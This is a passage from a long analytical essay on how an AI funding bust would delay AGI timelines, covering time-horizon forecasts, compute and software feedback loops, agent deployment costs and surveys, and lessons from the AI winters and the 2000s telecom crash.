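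A spending freeze delays distant milestones more, so misjudging how far away a milestone is matters more in a bust. If flat spending slowed time horizon growth 3.7-fold, the recent doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 16 months. Each required doubling that forecasters had failed to count would then add about 16 months to the wait instead of about four.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That shift would equal about five months of progress at the recent pace, or more than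 a year and a half with spending frozen.

The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may be much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates in the style of METR's with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 22 months at the recent pace and almost seven years under the freeze. Some gap is unsurprising, because work inside a company is less tidy than a benchmark task. Someone who thinks AGI requires month-long time horizons on real work should still expect a bust to delay it much longer than someone who trusts the benchmarks does.

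The power law may not hold everywhere either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As models passed through the easy range, extra compute would have seemed to help more than it really did. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the finding affects forecasts about longer tasks less than estimates of past growth.

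The AI Futures Project also has to guess what time horizon an automated coder needs. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut this requirement from three years to one after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were unsure whether any finite time horizon was the right threshold. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. This avoids guessing the required time horizon, but the speed-up is hard to measure.

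### Asking researchers what compute is worth

The estimate that ten times the compute yields 2.5 times the research effort comes from surveys and interviews of AI researchers. The project also polled researchers to estimate the effect of the tenfold cut. Researchers at AI companies know best which experiments they have had to postpone. But few have had to work with much less compute, because their companies have been adding it for years.

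Researchers may also be poor judges of their own productivity. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a METR study which found that people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them. Researchers might similarly overestimate the value of chips by thinking of all the experiments they would like to run and forgetting how few would be useful, or underestimate it by overlooking discoveries that depended on someone else having spare compute.

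An error in r would change the estimated slowdown, but less than proportionally. With b at 1, the tenfold cut slows progress five-fold if r is 2.5. If researchers had underestimated the damage and r were 5, progress would slow seven-fold. If r were 1.5, it would slow about four-fold. Even if its researchers needed few experiments, a company would still slow down a lot, because it would have much less compute for training.

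A company could get better evidence by giving similar research teams different compute budgets for several months and comparing what they discovered. The test would miss effects that take years to appear, but the estimate of r would then be based on a measurement instead of an opinion. The test would also show whether teams short of compute find ways to test their ideas with less of it, a possibility that neither model includes.

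### The software feedback loop

Both models would overestimate the delay if AI became good enough at research to make up for missing chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume it won't, and they accept that their model would no longer apply once a software feedback loop began.

The AI Futures Model includes the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but limits it because experiments need compute even when AI writes the code. In the model, unlimited coding labour would raise research effort only about 15-fold, although the project's range for that limit runs from 2 to about 200. Further acceleration has to come from research taste, since better judgement gets more out of each experiment.

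A loop that relies only on better taste accelerates if each doubling of research speed takes less time than the previous one, which happened in 38 percent of the project's simulations. With the median settings, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before, so ten doublings would take 26 times as long as the first. In the project's older *AI 2027* model, each doubling took 30 percent less time than the one before, so ten would take only 3.2 times as long as the first.

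In the accelerating case, a funding shock would make every doubling take longer, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But each doubling would still be shorter than the one before, and the loop could finish without new money. In the median case, the loop needs growing compute to keep its pace, so a long bust could stall it.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the dispute as depending on whether important discoveries can be made on small models. If so, AI researchers could make them on the chips that remain after a bust.

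The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. For the assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

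This is hard to reconcile with a model in which progress speeds up only when compute does. It suggests that the model Whitfill and colleagues built is already becoming out of date at one leading company, though it doesn't quite refute that model, which also counts experiment compute. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence has serious limits. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Most of the tasks had clear answers, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the team found most informative.

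METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is based on a company whose supply of chips was growing, so it can't rule out a bottleneck that would appear if the supply stopped. An AI that doubles the pace of research when chips are plentiful might speed it up much less when every experiment has to wait for chips.

The assessment has nevertheless made the project's compute-stop runs look dated, because they assumed the automated coder would still be three years away at the start of 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, most of the chips needed to reach that milestone are already running or on order. A bust in early 2027 could then delay the milestone mainly by forcing developers to give up chips they were using,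 and those that rent much of their computing power would be the most exposed.

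## Why deployed AI agents are more exposed to a downturn than the research behind them

AI agents may be able to do a kind of work years before many organisations use them for it. The capability date is when some system can do the work to a stated standard, such as a 50 percent success rate. The deployment date is when organisations use such systems widely, for instance when half of the firms doing the work give most of it to agents. Time horizon forecasts concern only the capability date. A bust that came too late to change that date could still delay deployment.

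A developer can demonstrate a capability once, on chips it already has, but a deployed agent needs computing power every time a customer uses it. Stewart's upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. The most capable models need more computing power per agent, so their wide use depends on data centres that a bust would postpone.

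Deployment also depends on customers, who may be short of money in a downturn. Before an agent is much use, a company has to connect it to its own software, decide what it may do unsupervised and train staff to check its work. The company pays for most of this before it saves anything, so the work is easy to postpone in a recession. And if a developer has been charging less than its agents cost to run, it needs investors to cover the difference and has to raise its prices when they stop.

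A recession might push some companies to automate sooner to save on wages. But that works only if agents reliably save money, and few companies have achieved such savings so far.

### What the surveys found

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear business value or poor risk controls. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma described most of the projects as early experiments "mostly driven by hype" (Outsourcing Today, *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will be canceled*). Gartner also cited a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but few companies had run agents for long by then, so the poll could not have measured how many projects would fail. The 40 percent figure is best read as the analysts' judgement. The analysts also complained of "agent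 washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots and assistants as agents. They thought only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40 percent of business applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5 percent. Both forecasts could come true, because a company might cancel an agent it was building and instead use one that a supplier had added to software it already paid for.

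Gartner's forecast that 40 percent of AI agent projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027 still has a year to run, and Gartner was repeating it in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). In November, SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reported a higher figure, but the two can't be compared directly. SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting business systems, counted companies, while Gartner's forecast is about projects. If 100 companies had ten projects each and 54 of them dropped one, they would have cancelled only 5.4 percent of the total. In SnapLogic's survey, 85 percent of companies also said they were ready to use agents more widely.

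Spending on agents has kept growing despite cancellations. Gartner expected companies to spend $206.5 billion on them in 2026, 139 percent more than in 2025, according to Blake's *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* (2026).

*State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by MIT's Project NANDA, reported that 95 percent of organisations saw no return on AI, which has become the best-known figure on the subject. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They relied mainly on what people told them and did not check company accounts. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percent.

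The bigger problem is that most of the organisations counted as failures in the 95 percent had never run a pilot. For AI tools built for a particular business task, the study found that 60 percent of organisations had considered one, 20 percent had tried one in a pilot and 5 percent had put one into regular use. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. Critics also pointed out that Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, which gives it an interest in showing that existing tools fall short.

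Fortune (2025) also reported that workers at more than 90 percent of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, though only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions. Any benefit from that use would not count as a return on a company's AI projects, and it would probably survive a cut in the company's technology budget.

Surveys from 2026 differ on whether returns have improved, partly because they measure different things. The consulting firm BCG found that nearly half of companies got meaningful value from AI, up from about 5 percent in 2025, mostly in narrow uses where results were easy to measure. McKinsey found that 37 percent reported any effect on earnings, the same as a year earlier, according to Blake's *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend* (2026). Gartner used a harder test and found that only 3 percent of organisations had made the cost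 savings they wanted through higher productivity, according to Kelly's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* (2026). A company whose programmers finish more work, but which employs just as many of them, could report meaningful value to BCG without having made the savings Gartner measured.

Even so, 85 percent planned to spend more, according to TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026). Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that business spending on AI had reached $176.8 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion the year before. It also found that companies spent 2.5 times their initial AI budgets in 2025, as Blake reports in *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* (2026). Menlo's figure for all business AI is smaller than Gartner's for agents alone, so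 the two firms must be counting different things, but both report very fast growth.

Much of this spending depends on savings that companies still only hope to make. In another survey, Gartner found that 22 percent of organisations had successfully spread AI across several business units or put it at the centre of how they work. About 11 percent of respondents did not know what their department had spent on AI in 2025. Finance directors would scrutinise budgets like these in a recession.

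### What an agent costs to run

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He started from a METR chart of the time horizon each model reached at each level of spending per task. Dividing the spending by the time horizon gives an hourly rate to compare with a human software engineer's rate of $120.

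At their cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. Costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks at its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as the engineer, and failed half the time. Ord concluded that practical use would fall further behind METR's time horizons because the newest abilities would be too expensive when they first appeared.

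The evidence for this is moderate at best. The chart covered few models. METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older model, so Ord suspected that these estimates were several times too high. The method probably overstates typical costs too. A model needs a large budget to finish the longest tasks it can manage, but it may finish most tasks near its time horizon for much less.

Ord also looked at each model when it was among the best available, and a given ability quickly gets cheaper after that. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses the hypothetical example of an agent copying a complex web tool at a cost of $50,000. If costs fell at the fastest rate Epoch AI considered, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Epoch AI warned that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in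 practice, which would make costs appear to fall faster than they do.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and estimates that it falls by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given score falls by about 66 percent a quarter at first, slowing to 32 percent two years later.

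One reader objected that investors pay for part of the fall in prices, because AI companies can sell at a loss. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate technical gains from cheaper chips and price competition. They looked at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. The overall price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they found that better methods alone cut it by a factor of about three. They had too little data on software tasks, the main work of today's agents, to rule out that prices there had not fallen.

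Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers now charge less than their agents cost to run. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), then made that price permanent instead of raising it to $3 as planned. This shows strong competition, but the price could still be profitable. Open-weight models also limit how far prices could rise after a bust. If a developer tripled its prices, many customers could switch to a slightly weaker model running on rented chips, which might be cheaper to rent by then.

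### When subsidies end

Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours and costs $240, at $120 an hour. An agent costs $50 per attempt and succeeds half the time, so it needs two attempts on average. An engineer spends half an hour checking each attempt, which costs $60. Each finished task then costs an average of $100 for the agent and $120 for checking, so the company saves $20.

Now suppose the $50 covered only a third of what the agent cost to run, a deliberately large subsidy. When investors stop covering the rest, the price rises to $150.

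| | Price per attempt | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | none | $240 |
| Agent with subsidy | $50 | $220 |
| Agent without subsidy | $150 | $420 |
| After one price halving | $75 | $270 |
| After two price halvings | $37.50 | $195 |

The task becomes worth automating again once the price has halved twice. At the rate Roodman and Bye measured, that takes about six and a half months. If better methods alone cut the price, by threefold a year, it would take about 15 months. So the end of subsidies would delay this use of agents by around a year, and less if researchers also made the agent more reliable. At a 90 percent success rate, the task would cost about $233 even at the full $150 price.

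Cheaper models can't remove the cost of checking. If each check took an hour, checking alone would cost $240 per finished task, so the agent would save nothing even if it were free. Another reader of Roodman and Bye similarly predicted that the full cost of finished and checked work would fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a benchmark score. Total bills may even rise, because companies give agents more complicated work as the agents improve. Blake reports that Gartner expects the cost of running the models behind a typical agent workflow to grow more than fivefold through 2028.

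### Whether organisations set the pace

Price is only part of the delay between capability and deployment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that when it transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their example is medicine. AI may well find promising drugs faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. Speeding up the trials means changing how regulators and drug companies test medicines.

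Two of the three had set out this argument at length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Some forecasters who expect much faster progress accept part of it. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) joined members of the AI Futures Project in predicting that AI would probably max out existing benchmarks by 2028 but would keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless strong AGI came first.

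If the pace of deployment depends on how quickly organisations adapt, a bust that slowed AI research for two years might barely delay it, because most companies would still be working out how to use the agents they already had. A recession that stopped those companies from retraining staff and rebuilding their software would delay deployment more. On this view, deployment depends more on customers' finances than on those of AI developers.

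The main reply is that AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt agents, so agents could help bring about AGI even if most offices hardly use them. An AI developer can use its own agents without paying retail prices or persuading a cautious customer, and much of its work is writing code that computers can test. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising fast, and Anthropic estimates that its model already leads about a quarter of its research. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens largely accepts that the labour market may change slowly but thinks this is not the most important question about AI.

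Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. That is good evidence against fully automated research in 2026. But agents that can't write a good paper can still speed research up by writing the code and running the experiments while people choose the questions. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that this kind of help is already valuable. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that slow adoption elsewhere must slow AI research, as long as developers can still pay for the chips.

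### From weak adoption to smaller research budgets

Much of the money for those chips comes from customers. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year and spends half of it on serving customers. It puts the other $20 billion into research, along with $20 billion from investors. If customers then spend a quarter less and the cost of serving them falls in proportion, the developer has $5 billion less for research, a cut of an eighth. But investors were paying for growth. If the fall in sales makes them halve their contribution, research loses another $10 billion, twice the first cut, and its budget falls to $25 billion.

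Having fewer customers does free some chips. If the developer in this example had rented its chips on long contracts, it would have to keep paying for the ones its customers no longer used, but it could run experiments on them for as long as it could pay the rent.

Large customers can cut their spending quickly. Microsoft had expected to spend more than $1 billion a year on Claude for its own staff, Blake reports, but cut that by over a third and moved employees to its own coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. The staff went on using AI, so the decision is weak evidence about whether agents are useful, but it still took more than $330 million a year off the projected bill. If many customers made similar cuts at once without moving to another AI product, developers would lose revenue well before any shortage of new data centres affected them. Google could keep paying for research out of its advertising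 profits, while a company that sells little besides AI would have to cut its research or find new investors during the bust.

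## What earlier busts did to research

Governments and companies cut their funding for AI research in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, in periods now called AI winters, though that funding was far smaller than today's. The telecommunications bust of 2000 to 2002 had little to do with AI, but the boom before it resembles the present one more closely, because companies borrowed heavily to build infrastructure before they had enough customers for it.

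### The cuts of the 1970s

In 1973 the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of work on factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but saw little value in trying to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the review and replies from other researchers, including Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory was the most important AI centre in Britain.

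Lighthill's review was less independent than it looked. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) found that the council had steered him towards the conclusions it expected, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about costs. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, and writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing Michie's funding.

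In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In 1969 Congress restricted the department to basic research with a direct military use, and AI laboratories came under pressure to show practical results. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that DARPA's payments to the three leading universities, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, hardly fell. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, and ended its speech recognition programme after five years at $3 million a year. The programme's director had intended to run it for another five years, which would have given researchers about $15 million more at the same rate. One of the systems, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, may have exceeded the programme's goals, but nobody had settled in advance how to test it.

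Haigh doubts that this was a winter at all. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. This growth shows that people were not leaving the field in large numbers, though not that funding held up. The cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose researchers were also the most likely to write memoirs.

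### The expert-system bust

The second winter was more severe. In the early 1980s, companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC boasted that two of these systems saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in 1985 at about $1 billion.

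Governments also put money into AI. One aim of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, was to build computers that understood ordinary language. Fear of falling behind Japan helped persuade the US government to spend more, and in 1983 DARPA announced a Strategic Computing programme with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

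Most buyers were disappointed. The systems failed outside the narrow situations their rules covered, and somebody had to keep the rules up to date. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that DEC needed 59 technical staff for this by 1989, and few companies could afford as many. Start-ups such as Symbolics had also been selling expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language. Sun's general-purpose workstations soon did the same work for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

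DARPA gave up its self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned its computing research towards high-speed numerical work, such as scientific simulation. Its spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, but civilian agencies made up for that cut by spending $8.5 million more. DARPA made deeper cuts later, reducing its budget for basic information science, which included AI, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992, having produced little that anyone could sell.

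### What researchers did in the winters

Research continued through both winters, and some of it became very valuable, including the speech recognition work that DARPA stopped funding in 1976. James and Janet Baker, two students in the programme, had ignored grammar and used statistics about which words tend to follow each other. They took the method to IBM, where their program needed about an hour to decode one spoken sentence. For a five-second sentence, that is about 700 times slower than real time.

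The Bakers founded their own company, Dragon Systems, in 1982, and DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984, after an eight-year gap. Late in 1993 the Bakers realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough to recognise continuous speech. Their 1997 product did so with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The gap in DARPA funding may have caused some delay, but for most of the two decades the method needed faster computers than were available.

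Neural networks had a similar history, except that they were already out of favour during the boom. A leading AI textbook of 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. In 1986, when expert systems were most fashionable, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Developers still use this method to train language models. By the 1990s, neural networks and rule-based AI were both unfashionable in universities, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers carried on under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, in 1997.

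Patents also increased, from about 100 AI-related patents granted in the United States in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although new rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the rise. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* remarks that AI "got more interesting" after people stopped caring about it. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, also in Communications of the ACM, describes how the field turned to probability and large collections of data during the winter. Senator traces part of this change to the bust. Writing rules by hand had proved too expensive, so researchers looked for ways to learn them from examples.

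That gives some support to Sutton's and Chollet's complaint that booms draw people away from better ideas, but it doesn't show that a bust speeds up the better ideas. Researchers revived backpropagation before the boom ended, and neural networks didn't have their great success until 2012, when AlexNet won an image recognition contest. Its creators trained it on two graphics chips that Nvidia had designed for video games. Purchases by gamers and office workers had funded better computer hardware during the two decades when AI researchers were short of money.

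### The telecom bust

The telecommunications boom began in 1997, after a change in the law opened local telephone markets to competition and engineers greatly improved optical fibre. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) describes market forecasts that turned out to be highly inaccurate. Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil* reports that industry officials claimed the internet was doubling every 90 days, which would be nearly 17-fold growth a year. It was really doubling about once a year.

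Capital spending by publicly traded American telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies went bankrupt. Using a fast link between Los Angeles and New York for a year cost $1.8 million in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002.

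That 60 percent fall returned the industry's spending to its level of about seven years earlier. The AI boom has been much steeper, so the same percentage cut would undo fewer years of growth. If hyperscalers' capital spending fell 60 percent from Vanguard's figure of $777 billion for 2026, it would be about $310 billion, more than they spent in 2024. Under the earlier assumptions about chip prices and lifetimes, the AI industry's stock of computing power would still grow by about a third in the first year.

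Much of the fibre was unused at first. The American Prospect cites a New York Times figure of $35 billion spent on laying 100 million miles of it in two years. In June 2001, only 5 percent of the fibre in the ground was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. With traffic doubling every year, filling the rest would have taken a little over four years. O'Trakoun (2025) concludes in *Seeing Double* that demand eventually caught up and the investment was not wasted.

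Some of the fibre laid during the 1990s telecom boom was probably never used, because better equipment let each fibre carry more traffic and newer fibre was better still. A contributor to a network operators' discussion, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, had the impression that companies never used much of the fibre from around 2000 but pulled newer fibre through the empty pipes laid beside it. The contributor had no data and asked others for some. If this account is right, data centres may follow the same pattern. Chips lose most of their value within a few years, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) points out, but the buildings and power lines would be ready for the next generation of chips.

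Those who bought cheaply after the crash did well. US LEC, a telephone company in North Carolina, expanded its network across 11 states partly by leasing capacity that others had overbuilt. Internet users also kept benefiting from what telecom companies had already built. But research on the next generation of equipment suffered. Noam (2006) writes that the equipment manufacturers collapsed and "telecom R&D withered", and dates the industry's recovery to 2004.

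### Computers in the same recession

The computer industry did much better in the same years. Doms compares what American businesses spent with how much equipment they got for it, adjusting for changes in price and quality.

| Change from the year before | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on computers | −23% | +8% | +25% |
| Computing equipment bought | −4% | +23% | +40% |
| Dollars spent on communications equipment | −21% | −10% | +15% |
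| Communications equipment bought | −18% | −8% | +17% |

In 2001 businesses cut their spending on computers by almost a quarter but still bought nearly as much computing equipment as the year before. By the end of 2003 they were spending only about 4 percent more than in 2000 but getting about two thirds more equipment. Falling prices cushioned the cut in spending, as Nesov's calculation assumes they would for AI. They helped buyers of communications equipment much less, because official prices for it fell by only about 3 percent a year, though Doms suspects that the true fall was faster.

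Computers improved more slowly after the crash. Their quality-adjusted price fell by 21 percent a year in the late 1990s and by 14 percent a year from 2000 to 2003. Growth in price-performance slowed from 1.27-fold to 1.17-fold a year, about a third slower on a logarithmic scale. The bust may not have caused the slowdown, since the rate was also 1.17-fold in the early 1990s, and the late 1990s look like the exception. Doms found the slowdown puzzling because weak demand normally pushes prices down faster.

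A slowdown of that size would delay growth in the computing power available for AI. If spending stayed level and chips improved 1.4-fold a year, computing power would take about seven years to grow tenfold. If the improvement slowed by a third, to 1.25-fold a year, it would take more than ten years.

### Research spending in recessions

Gadi Barlevy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, showed in 2007 that American companies spend more on research in booms than in recessions. In theory a recession is a good time for research, because a company with few orders loses little by moving its engineers from production to new products. Barlevy argues that companies favor booms because rivals soon copy a new product, so its inventor wants to launch it while customers are spending freely.

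Companies may also cut research because they can't borrow. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors examined about 13,000 French firms in a 2012 paper. Among firms with good access to credit, research took up a larger share of investment in bad times, as the theory predicts. Among firms that had trouble borrowing, the share fell sharply in recessions and did not rise by as much in recoveries, so each cycle left them with less research than steady conditions would have. If AI developers followed this pattern, Google and Microsoft would protect their AI research in a bust and might give it a larger share of their budgets, while developers that depend on outside money would cut back. But most of the French firms were small by comparison, and few are likely to have spent as large a share of their research budgets on computers.

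In a 2013 paper, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups were more likely to fail if they received their first venture capital in hot markets, when investors were funding many companies at once. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Investors seem to take bigger risks on unusual ideas when money is plentiful. A bust would therefore do the most harm to companies like Safe Superintelligence and Oak Lab, which are betting on approaches that the largest developers have neglected. This counts against the hope that a crash would free money for new ideas.

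### Who pays for better chips

In both AI winters, researchers who had lost their grants could still buy a better computer every few years. AI had funded almost none of the development of these computers. Senator notes that manufacturers made the specialised AI machines of the 1980s in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories. The loss of that market hardly affected chipmakers.

They would notice now, because AI takes so much of TSMC's newest production. If AI companies cut their orders by 60 percent, as much as telecom companies cut their spending, TSMC would lose about a third of the demand for that production, based on Chiam and colleagues' estimate of AI's share in 2026, or about half, based on their estimate for 2027. Phone and computer makers, whom AI companies have been outbidding, would take up some of the spare capacity, though probably at lower prices.

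The telecom bust offers two precedents for what would happen next. Computer makers had customers in every industry and kept improving their products. Telecom equipment makers depended on one group of customers who ran out of money together, and their research shrank. AI chipmakers were more like the computer makers until a few years ago, but are now more like the equipment makers.

They are much richer, though. If Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion fell by 60 percent, it would still be about $46 billion. That is almost exactly its quarterly revenue in mid-2025, according to *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, and Nvidia was developing new chips quickly then. So chip design would probably survive a bust as severe as the telecom one. New factories are more vulnerable, because TSMC has to commit to them years before it knows whether customers will want the chips.

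This difference makes the recovery after the AI winters weaker evidence that research would recover from a bust today. Speech recognition and neural networks recovered because computers became hundreds of times faster while few people were paying for AI. In a bust today, researchers would start with far more computing power, but further improvement would depend on a hardware industry that had just lost its best customers.

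### Customers and governments

AI is better protected than it was in 1973 or 1987 in at least one respect: people pay to use it. Haigh thinks early AI was so vulnerable partly because it had produced little with clear commercial potential, so laboratories had to keep persuading a few officials that success was near. Today much of the money comes from many businesses, and no single agency can cut it off.

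A company with large debts can go bankrupt despite high revenue. Gerena reports that telecom companies' annual sales in the Richmond Fed's district, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina, grew by more than half in five years, to $29.7 billion in 2000. Several of them still went bankrupt, because they had built networks for customers who never signed up and had cut prices to compete for those who did.

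Governments might also step in. DARPA's return to speech recognition shows that an agency can resume funding research it once cut, and several governments now treat AI as a matter of national security. But the sums are much larger now. Replacing 60 percent of the hyperscalers' capital spending would cost more than $460 billion a year, about half of what the United States spends on defence. A government could more easily support one developer. For example, a large country could pay OpenAI's $50 billion computing bill for 2026 if it thought the project important enough.

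Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says China may be less exposed to a bust because its policy favours using AI in factories, logistics and public services over building frontier models for their own sake. That focus would protect deployment better than research on AGI.

### How much three cases can prove

AI and the internet have recovered from three busts between them, but that is weak evidence that a technology always recovers. If each bust had a one-in-three chance of ending progress for good, there would still be about a 30 percent chance of three recoveries in a row. The sample is also biased, because historians write more about busts in technologies that later succeeded. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a larger study, which found that 37 of 51 major innovations in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries had led to bubbles.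 That makes a bubble in AI unsurprising, but it doesn't show how long the busts delayed research.

With more funding and researchers in the 1990s, neural networks might have succeeded a few years sooner, or they might still have had to wait for the same graphics chips. No one can test this, but the second possibility seems more likely, given how much computing power AlexNet needed. If so, the AI winters delayed progress very little, because the money that disappeared had not been paying for the computers, whereas AI investment now does.

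## How published forecasts treat money

Some of the best-known AGI forecasts were made when almost none of the money for developing computers came from AI, so forecasters had little reason to think about AI funding. Later forecasters added a term for spending to their models. Several now expect the yearly chance of AGI to drop when computing power stops growing at its recent rate, and an investment bust could make that drop come sooner.

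### Forecasts with no funding term

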